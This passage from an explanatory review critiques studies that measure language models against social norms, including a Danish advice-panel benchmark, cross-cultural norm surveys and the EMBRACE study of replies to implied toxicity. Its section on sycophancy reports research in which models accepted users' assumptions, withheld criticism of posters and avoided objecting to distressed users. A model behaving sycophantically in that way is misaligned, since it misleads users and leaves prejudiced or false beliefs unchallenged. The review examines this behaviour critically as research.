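2. **List the panel's advice.** Another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, listed each action that the guests had advised or advised against, and removed duplicates and jokes. It turned "do not buy this apple" into "buy this apple", marked as not advised, so that opposite advice about the same action could be compared.
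3. **Ask the models.** Each model received only the dilemma and a question such as "What should I do?" The researchers listed the actions in its answer in the same way.
4. **Match the lists.** Gemma 3 27B compared each of the model's suggestions with each of the panel's. Two suggestions match if they involve the same actions in the same order, under the same conditions and with the same people. Motives don't count.

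The average dilemma had 6.74 actions that the panel advised and 1.37 that it advised against.

Human checks found the matching fairly reliable, with errors in 4.2% of 1,095 pairs. The dilemmas were less reliable, as annotators found a problem in 74 of 300, most often a missing detail that could have changed their own advice. A model may therefore differ from the panel simply because the guests heard more of the story.

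Let $A$ be the set of matched pairs in which the model and the panel take the same stance, and $C$ the set in which they take opposite stances. The study's two scores are

$$\text{Stated Agreement Accuracy} = \frac{|A|}{|S_{\text{model}}| + |S_{\text{panel}}|}, \qquad \text{Explicit Agreement Accuracy} = \frac{|A|}{|A| + |C|},$$

where $S_{\text{model}}$ and $S_{\text{panel}}$ are the two lists of advice. Stated agreement falls when either side mentions something that the other does not. Explicit agreement ignores such items and considers only the actions that both sides mention. The overall score is the average of the two.

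Here is a small invented case, based on the headphones dilemma.

| Action | Panel | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Tell her that he misses her attention | Advised | Advised |
| Agree on times without headphones | Advised | Advised |
| Raise it in front of the children | Advised against | Advised |
| Ask whether she needs more quiet | Advised | Not mentioned |
| Suggest couples therapy | Not mentioned | Advised |
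| Plan an evening out together | Not mentioned | Advised |
| Buy headphones that let in sound | Not mentioned | Advised |

The panel's list has four items and the model's has six. Three items match, and two of those have the same stance. Stated agreement is therefore $2/(6+4) = 0.20$, explicit agreement is $2/3 \approx 0.67$, and their average is 0.43.

Suppose the model had given exactly the panel's four pieces of advice. Explicit agreement would be 1, but stated agreement would be $4/(4+4) = 0.5$, because each shared item counts once in the numerator and twice in the denominator. The average would be 0.75, although the two lists are identical. Doubling the numerator would fix this. The paper's appendix on the metrics does not mention the problem and discusses only whether answer length affects explicit agreement.

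Strictly, 0.5 is the ceiling only if each suggestion can match at most one other, and the study's procedure has no such rule. If the model repeated one of the four suggestions in different words, and both versions matched the same item on the panel's list, there would be five matched pairs and nine items. The repetition would raise stated agreement to $5/9 \approx 0.56$. Removing duplicates should prevent most such cases, so 0.75 is still a reasonable practical maximum for the average.

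### Did the best model win by writing less?

The reported averages should therefore be read against a maximum of about 0.75.

| Model | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.568 | 0.559–0.576 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.522 | 0.513–0.530 |
| GPT-5 | 0.521 | 0.513–0.529 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.516 | 0.506–0.525 |
| Odin Large | 0.484 | 0.475–0.493 |

Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, clearly ranked first. The next three were too close to separate, and Odin Large, from a Danish company, ranked last. The order was much the same across topics, though all the models agreed with the panel more on topics such as noisy neighbours, shared homes and plant-based diets. Kostiuk and colleagues also report that Mistral Small beat the much larger Mistral Large, but they left Mistral Large out of the table of intervals.

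They suggest that style played a part. Mistral Small tended to write shorter answers with looser phrases such as "you could consider", while Mistral Large was more likely to write long lists of instructions. Stated agreement penalizes long lists. Suppose the panel gives eight pieces of advice, which is about average, and two models each match four of them with the same stance. One model makes eight suggestions in total and the other makes 16. Their stated agreement is $4/16 = 0.25$ and $4/24 \approx 0.17$. Explicit agreement is 1 for both, so the average of the two scores is 0.04 lower for the longer answer, even though its eight extra suggestions might all be good. That difference is almost as large as the gap between Mistral Small and GPT-5.

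The appendix could not detect this effect, which is in the half of the average that doesn't measure explicit agreement. Explicit agreement doesn't depend on the number of unmatched suggestions, so length predictably made little difference to it.

However, Mistral Small used the most modal verbs, such as "should" and "could", and the researchers think this may mean that it offered more suggestions per dilemma. If so, a penalty for long lists can't explain its lead. Vague suggestions might explain it, since "talk to her about it" is easier to match than a detailed plan for the conversation. The researchers could settle the question by reporting how many suggestions each model made and scoring the same number from each. Until then, the ranking is poor evidence that Mistral Small has a better grasp of Danish norms than GPT-5.

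Gemma's second place is even less certain. Gemma also did the matching, and it finished only 0.001 ahead of GPT-5, so a slight bias toward its own phrasing could have put it ahead.

### Celebrities as judges of what is normal

The scores also depend on whether the panel's advice reflects Danish norms. The guests are celebrities, politicians and other public figures, and the producers try to vary their gender, age, occupation and region. Kostiuk and colleagues argue that the programme's popularity since 2003 suggests that it mirrors Danish norms, and point out that it has given rise to named social rules. The advice is also useful for testing because it exists mainly as audio, so models are less likely to have seen it in training.

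But people can enjoy a programme without agreeing with its guests. Producers pick dilemmas that make good radio, and these often have no obvious answer. Guests on national radio may keep unpopular opinions to themselves, and they also want to be entertaining. Because they are well known, they may have little experience of some listeners' problems, such as depending on a boss who hands out the worst shifts.

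As a result, the panel is better evidence of what Danes can say in public without embarrassment than of what most of them think or do. That may be a reasonable standard for a chatbot, since its advice should also be publicly defensible. But three guests are too few to represent a country. The researchers could test the panel by showing its advice on a few hundred dilemmas to a representative sample of Danes and asking whether they agree. Scoring a second panel on the same dilemmas would also provide a human benchmark for the models.

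### Norms in 90 societies

Even a perfect Danish benchmark could not show whether a model had learned anything specific to Denmark, because the model might do well with advice that people across much of Europe would accept. Kostiuk and colleagues plan to adapt the dilemmas for other countries, which would help to distinguish knowledge specific to Denmark from knowledge of more widely shared norms.

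A much larger survey already allows such comparisons for simpler norms. For *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) asked more than 25,000 people in 90 societies to rate 150 combinations of a behaviour and a situation, such as arguing at a party, from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). For *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) then asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average ratings.

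Within a society, the models were good at telling acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. Their estimates correlated with the survey at 0.83 to 0.87. This fits *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), which found that models predicted such norms better than nearly all individual people.

The models did much worse at telling societies apart. The spread of their estimates across societies was only 43% to 49% of the real spread. For a typical scenario, the correlation between estimated and real differences was 0.23 to 0.33. Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. GPT-5's correlation averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the training text contains more about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour because people write about them more openly.

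Asking the models in the local language widened the differences between societies in their answers but did not reliably make those differences more accurate. Algeria and Saudi Arabia had used the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the difference between the two countries in either English or Arabic.

When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude's ratings were closest to its estimates for Australia, followed by the United States. But these default ratings were not especially close to those of real Americans, who ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness among the 90 societies.

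The survey is limited as a benchmark because its samples were not nationally representative. On average, 70% of respondents in each society were students. But when the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about students, its accuracy hardly improved, so the large share of students probably doesn't explain the poor results.

### Norms that change

A written record of a norm should also include its date. Workers labelled *Social Chemistry 101* between November 2019 and May 2020, and Galarnyk and colleagues tested their models in August 2024. If a model disagrees with the labels, it could be wrong, or the norm could have changed since the labelling. The Danish dataset has the same problem because it combines episodes from several years, but it records each episode's date, so researchers could check whether models agree more with recent panels.

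Eriksson and colleagues tested whether models can describe such changes. They used 120 scenarios from 26 societies that an earlier survey had covered between 2000 and 2003, and asked each model for one set of ratings for the present and another for 20 years earlier. They then checked whether the model got the direction of change right.

| Model | Correct direction | Correct without headphones |
|---|---|---|
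| GPT-5 | 52% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 62% |
| Always guessing "more permissive" | 56% | 51% |

Only Gemini did better than the constant guess. The right-hand column leaves out ten scenarios about listening to music on headphones, which became much more acceptable as portable players and phones spread. Without those scenarios, the correlation between estimated and real change fell from 0.24 to −0.08 for GPT-5 and from 0.23 to almost zero for Claude. Both models' estimates reflected the change in attitudes to headphones but little other change. Asking a model what has changed would therefore be an unreliable way to update its norms, and fresh surveys are a safer basis.

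### Disagreement within a society

Each of these formats can also hide disagreement. Most rules in *Social Chemistry 101* have labels from only one worker, so the dataset records that worker's guess about how many people agree instead of a count. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no culture has a "ground truth" set of norms and that people within each culture differ, but a label of "violated" doesn't record the view of someone who thinks the behaviour was fine.

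The Danish method combines the advice of all the guests into one reference list, which can contradict itself when guests disagree. In one dilemma, a father asks his adult child to sign away an inheritance in favour of two young half-siblings. If one guest says to sign and another says not to, the list could contain "sign" both as advised and as not advised. A model that recommended signing would match both entries, agreeing with one and conflicting with the other, so its explicit agreement would be 0.5. It would get the same score for recommending against signing. The clean-up step may remove one of the entries, but then the model is scored only against the remaining guest's advice.

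The best remedy is to collect many judgements on each case and keep them all. The Allen Institute for AI did this in Scruples, a dataset with more than 625,000 ethical judgements on 32,000 real-life anecdotes, or about 20 for each. An evaluator can then compare a model's answers with the whole distribution, as with opinion surveys, and treat close splits differently from lopsided ones. If people split 19 to 1, disagreeing with the majority is a clear error. If they split 11 to 9, it isn't, but the model would be wrong to tell the user that everyone agrees.

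## Labelling implied opinions and the reply a norm expects

Annotators have even more room to disagree when a user only hints at an insult. They first have to decide whether the message contains an insult, and then whether the reply goes along with it. In *EMBRACE*, Aldayel and Alokaili collected both judgements to check whether replies took the expected stance. An earlier study compared how well models classify implied and explicit opinions, and how much certainty they express when answering them.

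### Fewer refusals for implied hostility

Aldayel, Alokaili and Alahmadi (2024), in *Covert Bias*, tested two small models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, on misogyny and religious bigotry. They gave the models hostile comments and searched the replies for set phrases. They counted "I cannot fulfill" as a refusal, "I am not sure" as uncertainty, and a reply with no such phrase as direct. The models refused less often when the hostility was implied. On religion, the models tended to answer directly when the hostility was implied and to refuse when it was open.

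A direct answer may condemn or endorse the comment, and the researchers left that distinction for later work. They also defined "implied" loosely. In one source, it included tweets that only gave information or expressed an opinion about something else, so the models may have had little to refuse in some of these tweets.

### Two scores for a classifier

The same study had the models sort messages into "hateful" and "neutral", which shows why the choice of score matters. For each class, precision $P$ is the share of messages placed in the class that belong there. Recall $R$ is the share of messages belonging to the class that the model finds. The F1 score combines them:

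$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The false positive rate for a class is the share of messages outside the class that the model wrongly places in it:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN},$$

where $FP$ counts those wrongly placed messages and $TN$ counts the ones the model correctly leaves out.

Aldayel and colleagues deliberately fine-tuned versions of both models on hateful comments alone, and these versions then called every message hateful. Their F1 for the hateful class was 0.97 on open misogyny and 0.65 on implied misogyny. The scores differed only because about 93% of the open messages were hateful, compared with half of the implied ones. The problem is easier to see in macro F1, which was only 0.48 and 0.32 because the F1 for neutral messages was 0, and easiest to see in the false positive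 rate for "hateful", which was 100%.

The paper concludes that models recognise open hate better than implied hate, but the mix of hateful and neutral messages could explain much of the difference. One pair of results appears to be in the wrong columns. For Mistral without extra training, the paper lists F1 scores of 0.97 for hateful messages and 0.03 for neutral ones on implied misogyny. These scores can't both be right, because half of those messages are neutral and a model with so few errors on hateful messages must have classified most neutral ones correctly. The scores do fit the open messages. If the columns are swapped, Mistral's macro F1 is 0.65 on implied misogyny and 0.50 on open misogyny, the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

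### From a conversation to an expected stance

Aldayel and Alokaili studied whether a reply agrees with the user's opinion, a question *Covert Bias* had left open. Their procedure has five steps.

1. **Collect exchanges.** They gathered 3,623 pairs of a user's message and a reply. Of these, 2,105 came from DIALOCONAN, a set of dialogues in which an expert answers hateful remarks. Another 948 came from threads on X, and 570 came from two collections of chatbot logs, ToxicChat and WildChat.
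2. **Label the user's message.** Annotators marked it as openly toxic, implicitly toxic or neutral. They also marked the user's stance toward the previous reply, if there was one.
3. **Label the reply.** Its stance could be agreement, disagreement, neutrality or a change of topic. Its certainty could be certain, uncertain, refusing to engage or unmarked.
4. **Apply the norm.** A toxic message calls for disagreement, while a neutral one permits agreement or neutrality.
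5. **Compare the replies.** Norm alignment is the degree to which replies take the expected stance, which the researchers compared across experts, ordinary people and chatbots.

Two paid annotators labelled each turn, and one of the researchers checked the results. The annotators saw the whole conversation, which helps when a remark's meaning depends on context. But seeing an indignant reply could make an annotator think the message before it was toxic. The dataset would then contain too many cases in which people appear to recognise and oppose an insult.

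### What the agreement scores mean

Two annotators who label at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often they agree and $p_e$ is how often chance alone would make them agree, given how often each uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0.

*Not All Counterhate Tweets Elicit the Same Replies* (Albanyan, Hassan and Blanco, 2023) is the source of the X threads. Two annotators judged whether people agreed with a tweet that countered hate, and they gave the same answer 91.1% of the time. About 49% of the labels were "yes" and 51% "no", so chance agreement was about $0.49^2 + 0.51^2 = 0.50$. Kappa is therefore $(0.911-0.50)/(1-0.50) = 0.82$.

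The scores in *EMBRACE* were mostly lower:

| Label | Human dialogues | Chatbot logs |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of the user's message | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| User's stance toward the previous reply | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Stance of the reply | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Certainty of the reply | 0.63 | 0.61 |

The agreement scores for toxicity matter most because the expected stance depends on the toxicity label. If the three toxicity labels were equally common, a kappa of 0.40 would mean that the annotators gave different labels to 40% of messages, and a kappa of 0.57 would mean 29%. If one label was much more common than the others, they differed less often, but the paper doesn't report the raw agreement. The score of 0.83 is less impressive than it looks because one of the options for the user's stance was "initial message", which is easy to apply, and ToxicChat contains only first messages.

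Labels with this much disagreement can still show a large difference between groups. But they are a weak basis for judging a single reply, or for finer comparisons between implied and open toxicity, because a message of one kind could easily be labelled as the other.

### How earlier datasets recorded the hidden meaning

Other researchers have also found implied hostility hard to label. For *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) collected tweets from US hate groups and removed those with obvious slurs. Three crowd workers then labelled each remaining tweet as open hate, implied hate or not hate, a choice much like the one in *EMBRACE*. All three agreed on only 45.6% of the tweets.

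The researchers next divided implied hate into six types:

- white grievance, which presents the majority as the real victims of racism;
- incitement, such as praise for Nazism;
- language that treats a group as inferior;
- irony;
- stereotypes and misinformation;
- threats and intimidation.

Crowd workers found these distinctions too subtle, so the researchers trained three assistants over several sessions. The assistants' agreement reached 0.61 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, and was 0.55 in a later check. The 0.57 for chatbot logs in *EMBRACE* is therefore ordinary for this kind of work, and the 0.40 for human dialogues is low. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

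ElSherief and colleagues also labelled each of their 6,346 implicitly hateful tweets with its target and a written statement of what the tweet implied. They took this idea from *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019), in which crowd workers annotated 44,671 posts. For instance, "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" implies that women are less qualified. Workers agreed 76% of the time on whether a post was offensive. They agreed 94% of the time on whether the writer might belong to the targeted group, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.17. The answer was "yes" for about one post in twenty, so two people who nearly always said "no" would have agreed almost as often.

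*EMBRACE* has no written statement of what each message implies. Two annotators could read the remark about Chinese food in opposite ways, as blaming Chinese people or as mocking the phrase "Chinese virus", and both choose "implicitly toxic", which would hide their disagreement. Without a written statement, the reply's stance is also ambiguous, because "Right, a virus has no nationality" opposes the first reading and supports the second.

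*Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) divides implied hate into shallow, targeted and context-dependent cases, and uses a different detection method for each. The food remark would probably count as context-dependent. The older collections are still used as tests. *When to Invoke* (2026) uses *Latent Hatred* alongside ToxiGen, a set of about 274,000 machine-written statements about 13 minority groups.

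But a detector can score well on such a test without recognising implied meaning. *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (2026) counts every offensive post in the *Social Bias Frames* data as hate, including the openly offensive ones. GPT-4o also struggled with indirect language and often misread hate expressed through metaphor, according to research cited in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026).

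### Who disagreed with toxic messages

Aldayel and Alokaili found that people mostly took the expected stance. Experts disagreed with toxic messages at high rates, especially when the toxicity was open. Chatbots disagreed less often. They were more likely to agree with open toxicity than with implied toxicity, which they more often answered neutrally.

They also hedged or refused to engage more often than people did. Of the human replies, 91.1% had no marker of certainty. The pattern of stances differed between the groups by more than chance would explain (chi-square test, $p<0.001$), but this test does not show why.

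The paper's discussion section partly contradicts these results. It repeats that chatbots agreed more with open toxicity, but then says they remain agreeable "particularly when opinions are implicitly framed". The results support only the weaker claim that chatbots sometimes agree with implied toxicity. The discussion also attributes "high confidence" to people, although nearly all of their replies had no marker of it. The annotators recorded plain disagreement as unmarked rather than certain, though it may sound confident.

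### People and chatbots had different jobs

The experts' replies come from *Human-Machine Collaboration Approaches to Build a Dialogue Dataset for Hate Speech Countering* (Bonaldi, Dellantonio and colleagues, 2022). Two people with more than ten years' experience of answering hate online wrote 222 fictitious dialogues between a hater and an NGO worker. The researchers then produced more than 3,000 dialogues by joining existing pairs of hateful remarks and replies, paraphrasing replies, or having language models write whole conversations. Three trained interns edited the results.

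Bonaldi and colleagues wanted examples for training systems to counter hate, so they kept the hateful remarks simple and stereotypical and ended every exchange with the reply. The task required replies to oppose the remarks, so the high disagreement rate doesn't show how often experts would object to a hint in ordinary conversation. Some of the "expert human" text also began as a language model's output.

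Their design also undermines the findings about users. Aldayel and Alokaili report that users with implied opinions disagreed earlier in conversations with people than in those with chatbots, and they use a psychological theory of persuasion to explain how users react to replies. But many of the users who talked to people were fictional characters whose reactions the dataset's creators had chosen.

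The replies on X came from real people, but the sample overrepresents disagreement with hateful tweets. Albanyan and colleagues were studying what happens after someone counters a hateful tweet, so they kept only threads with a counter-tweet and left out those in which everyone went along with the hate or ignored it. Even in the threads they kept, 51% of the people who answered the counter-tweet disagreed with it, and 40% of those, or about one in five overall, supported the original hate. This suggests that the norm has less support on X than the chosen counter-tweets imply.

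Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *ToxicChat* that people on social media usually post their views, while chatbot users often ask questions or give instructions. Their dataset, also called ToxicChat, contains messages that people sent to Vicuna, an early open chatbot, between March 30 and April 12, 2023. WildChat contains ChatGPT logs. One message that *EMBRACE* classes as implicitly toxic is "Make a joke on prophet." If the chatbot tells a joke, the annotator may record its compliance as agreement, although the user has stated no opinion to agree with.

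Compliance with requests could explain why chatbots agreed more with open toxicity. The label covers sexual content and threats as well as prejudice, so it could include a request for an explicit story, which an early chatbot might have written. That would be a safety failure if the developer had forbidden such stories, but it would reveal little about how the chatbot responds to a bigoted opinion. Conversely, a chatbot that declines to write a racist joke has respected the norm, yet its reply may count as neutral because it doesn't argue with anyone.

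Researchers could test this explanation by comparing the results for requests with those for statements of opinion. A fairer comparison between people and chatbots would give them the same remarks and the same role, for instance by asking people to answer as a general-purpose assistant. In the existing data, people also disagreed with neutral messages more often than chatbots did, which suggests that people in these conversations opposed the other speaker partly out of habit.

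### Political opinions among the toxic messages

Some examples in *EMBRACE* are hard to call toxic from their words alone. One asks people to share a post "if you think homeless veterans should be housed before any refugees". It could imply that refugees are undeserving, and in DIALOCONAN the speaker is a character the writers created as a hater. From an unknown user, it could also be a sincere view about who should get scarce housing first.

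A chatbot that set out the arguments for and against this priority would satisfy Overton pluralism, but its reply would fail under the rule in *EMBRACE* because it was neutral. If a fifth of the messages labelled toxic were like this one, a model that opposed every real insult and answered the rest even-handedly would take the expected stance on only 80% of them. Another model could score 100% by opposing every message, including the legitimate opinions.

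Another message labelled implicitly toxic asks how to force a citizen in Russia to do their job. It mentions coercion and a country, but makes no claim about Russians. By contrast, "We don't need to make everything about race" is labelled neutral, though some readers would hear it as dismissing complaints about racism. These few examples show that the norm needs a more precise trigger than "toxic", though not how common such cases are. An annotator could first write down the claim that degrades a group, and the reply would then be expected to disagree with that claim. If nobody can identify such a claim, the reply should not be required to take any particular stance.

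### Is it sycophancy?

Aldayel and Alokaili connect their result to sycophancy. Much of the research on sycophancy uses factual questions. For example, *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which users said things like "I believe the answer is X", and models from seven families agreed with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average.

Implied prejudice more closely resembles another kind of sycophancy, in which the user also leaves the belief unstated. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied how eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, protect a user's self-image. In one example, a person who had nearly been hit by a car while longboarding asked how to become more fearless. GPT-4o offered strategies, while a human adviser said that fear was useful. Across about 3,000 requests for advice, models accepted the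 user's assumptions in 90% of replies, compared with 60% for people. In posts about personal conflicts where Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault, models told the poster they had done nothing wrong in 42% of cases.

A model that accepts a dangerous assumption about longboarding may also accept an insulting one about a nationality, but Cheng and colleagues did not test that. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) comes closer to testing for prejudice. When instructed to agree, a Mistral model gave many replies that other models judged to be biased. This shows that an instruction can produce prejudiced agreement, but it does not show that the model would agree without one.

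Neutral replies are harder to classify. A chatbot might answer the food remark neutrally because it failed to detect the insult, detected it but avoided a confrontation, or interpreted the remark as ambiguous. *EMBRACE* cannot distinguish these explanations. A method that Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) used in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* can help. They gave seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same Reddit posts in two ways. First they asked for comments on what an unnamed person had written or done. Then they sent the post as if the user had written it.

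In the first condition, the models often criticised the behaviour in posts about personal conflicts. When they answered the supposed writer, they withheld between 27.7% (Claude) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3) of those criticisms. GPT-5 withheld 40.6%. On 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions, models almost never went from disagreement to full agreement. Instead, they conceded part of the user's case or took no position. Li and colleagues call taking no position evasive sycophancy. It resembles the neutrality in *EMBRACE*, except that here the model had already disagreed with the post.

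Part of this shift may come from the instructions. The first condition asked for an assessment and the second contained only the post, so a model may have stayed neutral because it wasn't asked for its judgement. Another comparison avoids this problem by changing only what the model knew about the user's mood. When the researchers told GPT-4o that the user had been feeling distressed, the share of its disagreements that turned into non-committal replies rose by 57.9 percentage points. That figure comes from only about 40 posts, and Claude's responses to opinions hardly changed. Still, some models become less willing to object when a user seems vulnerable, so a lonely user who makes a prejudiced remark may be less likely to hear an objection.

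How researchers count neutral replies can also change the result. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures agreement with users' opinions after removing replies with no clear stance. A model that agrees with 20 remarks, disagrees with 20 and answers 60 neutrally has an agreement rate of 20% with the neutral replies included and 50% without them. Neither rate measures how often the model avoided an objection it should have made, so evaluators should report the shares of agreeing, disagreeing and neutral replies.

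A test for sycophancy needs to vary the user's opinion. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) does this with users who agree, disagree or have no view. This distinguishes a model that gives all three the same opinion from a sycophantic one that changes its answer to match the user. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) places the user on each side of 60 disputes and reverses the order in which the sides appear.

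The same approach would work for the food remark. An evaluator could first ask the model what an unnamed person meant by it, to check that the model sees the possible insult. The evaluator could then present the remark as the user's own, once after a complaint about Chinese people and once after a complaint about the phrase "Chinese virus". A model that recognises the insult should object only in the first conversation.

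## Training models on implied opinions

A model needs training to object to the right remark, and the second half of *EMBRACE* is about training. Aldayel and Alokaili conclude that adding implied opinions to the training data helps to create "socially aware models". But they trained classifiers that judge replies, not chatbots that write them, and judging by most of the scores, the implied examples seem to have made little difference even to the classifiers.

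### Classifiers that judge replies

Each classifier takes a user's message and the reply to it, and outputs "Agree" or "Disagree". The researchers removed neutral replies and changes of topic. They kept all the training examples in which the user's opinion was not implied, and added 0%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% or 100% of those in which it was. They repeated this for five different splits of the data into training and test sets.

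Two of the four classifiers were small language models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned with low-rank adapters. The other two started from Sentence-BERT, a model that turns a text into a list of 384 numbers. One took a weighted sum of those numbers, and the other passed them through a small neural network.

The paper calls the examples without implied hostility "explicit". But the training and test sets together are about as large as the whole collection, so the "explicit" group probably includes harmless messages as well as openly hostile ones.

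### Learning from incomplete labels

Implied opinions are hard to label, so Aldayel and Alokaili used positive-unlabelled learning for the two Sentence-BERT classifiers. This method is for data in which only some positive cases have labels and no negative ones do. Wu (2022) gives the example of medical records in *Fairness-aware Model-agnostic Positive and Unlabeled Learning*. These records list diagnosed diseases, but a patient without a diagnosis may still be ill. *EMBRACE* adapts the version that Jung and Wang (2024) developed in *Fairness-Aware Online Positive-Unlabeled Learning* and applied to toxic posts, only some of which users report.

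The method estimates false alarms by subtraction. Let $\pi$ be the share of all posts that are toxic, $t$ the share of known toxic posts that the classifier flags, and $u$ the share of all posts that it flags. Correctly flagged posts make up $\pi t$ of the total, so the false alarms must make up $u - \pi t$. Adding the toxic posts that the classifier misses gives the total error:

$$\pi(1-t) + (u - \pi t).$$

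Suppose 20% of posts are toxic, and a classifier flags 70% of the known toxic posts and 20% of all posts. The toxic posts it misses make up $0.2 \times 0.3 = 6\%$ of all posts, and the harmless posts it flags make up $0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.7 = 6\%$. The total error is therefore 12%, which can be calculated without any labelled harmless posts. Training minimises a smoother version of this sum.

The calculation works only if $\pi$ is known and the labelled toxic posts resemble the unlabelled ones. The second condition is doubtful for implied hostility, which users are probably slower to report than slurs.

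Jung and Wang also found that the method tends to flag too many harmless posts, and these errors can affect some groups more than others. In one set of Wikipedia comments, 36% of those containing terms about sexuality were toxic, compared with 9% of the rest, so a classifier may learn to treat the terms as a sign of toxicity. To counter this, they added a penalty during training for error rates that differ between groups.

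### The equal-opportunity constraint

Aldayel and Alokaili kept a penalty of this kind but redefined the groups as implied and open opinions. The constraint they name is equal opportunity, which requires the same true positive rate in both groups:

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = 1, A = 0) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = 1, A = 1).$$

Here $Y = 1$ means the reply agrees with the user, $\hat Y = 1$ means the classifier predicts that it does, and $A$ is 0 for implied opinions and 1 for open ones. A classifier that finds 80 of 100 agreeing replies to open opinions should also find 40 of 50 agreeing replies to implied ones. This is a sensible aim because if a classifier detected agreement only with open hostility, a chatbot that agreed with implied hostility would look safe.

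The paper describes the constraint inconsistently. The main text says that it keeps false positive rates similar, while the appendix says that it equalises true positive rates. The penalty defined in the appendix uses gaps in both true positive and true negative rates, which is closer to equalized odds, the constraint that Jung and Wang used.

The appendix also lists a fully labelled "positive-negative" setting for both Sentence-BERT classifiers. If that setting produced the published scores, the experiment did not test positive-unlabelled learning.

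A classifier can also satisfy equal opportunity without learning anything. One that always predicts "Disagree" finds none of the agreeing replies in either group, and one that always predicts "Agree" finds all of them. Both have a gap of zero, so a small gap is a good result only if the classifier is also accurate.

### What the scores show

The table gives the macro F1 score for each share of the implied examples, averaged over the five splits.

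| Classifier | No training | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.131 | 0.942 | 0.936 | 0.941 | 0.940 | 0.930 | 0.944 |
| Llama 3 | 0.462 | 0.423 | 0.434 | 0.464 | 0.399 | 0.487 | 0.480 |
| Linear | – | 0.764 | 0.775 | 0.737 | 0.738 | 0.695 | 0.654 |
| Neural network | – | 0.202 | 0.208 | 0.202 | 0.182 | 0.197 | 0.191 |

A baseline for these scores is a classifier that always gives the same answer. In the test data, 61.7% of replies to implied opinions disagreed and 16.2% agreed, so 79.2% of the non-neutral replies disagreed. Always answering "Disagree" would therefore give an F1 of $2 \times 0.792 / 1.792 = 0.88$ for disagreement and 0 for agreement, an average of 0.44. The same calculation gives 0.39 for open opinions. Always answering "Agree" would give an average of 0.17 for implied opinions and 0.26 for open ones.

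Llama's scores, from 0.40 to 0.49, are close to what a classifier would get by always answering "Disagree". The neural network's scores, around 0.20, are what a classifier would get by always answering "Agree". Aldayel and Alokaili report that Llama rarely labelled disagreement as agreement and that the neural network often did, and constant answers would produce the same pattern. They treat Llama's similar false positive rates for implied and open opinions as a sign of fairness and robustness, although they also say that it avoided "Agree" even when that was correct. Mistral learned the same task almost perfectly with the same kind of adapter, so a fault in Llama's setup seems a more likely explanation for its low scores than a lack of ability.

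Mistral scored 0.942 with no implied examples and 0.944 with all of them. The examples may have made little difference because a reply such as "That's unfair to refugees" can be recognised as disagreement without understanding the remark before it. Mistral could also have learned to recognise the sources. Most of the expert replies came from a dataset written to oppose hate, so a campaigner's tone would be a good clue to disagreement. Training on replies alone, or testing on a source excluded from the training data, would show how much these shortcuts contributed.

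The linear classifier's score fell from 0.775 with 10% of the implied examples to 0.654 with all of them. This drop is weak evidence that the implied examples hurt performance, because the score varied widely between splits and the paper's tests found no significant difference between any two of its versions.

The scores show no critical threshold at 30%, although Aldayel and Alokaili describe one, above which Mistral and the linear classifier behave consistently. Between 20% and 30%, Mistral's score went from 0.941 to 0.940 and the linear classifier's from 0.737 to 0.738, while Llama had its lowest score at 30%.

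The significance tests for Mistral do not fit the scores either. McNemar's test compares two classifiers using the cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong. For Mistral trained with 0% and 100% of the implied examples, the paper reports a p-value of about $10^{-88}$. An exact test could give a value that small only if one version got at least about 290 cases right that the other got wrong. Each test set had only about 640 cases after neutral replies were removed, and two classifiers that score 0.942 and 0.944 could hardly differ on that many. The untrained model's score of 0.131 would fit such a difference, so the tests labelled 0% probably used the untrained model. Mistral's other versions did not differ significantly from one another.

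The best evidence for including implied examples is that Mistral's false positive rates differed more between implied and open opinions when it was trained on few implied examples. The main scores combine the two groups, so an improvement on implied opinions might not be visible. The researchers also added implied examples without removing any others, so any benefit could have come from the extra data. A fairer test would keep the training set the same size and report separate scores for implied and open opinions.

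### Why a good judge may still write bad replies

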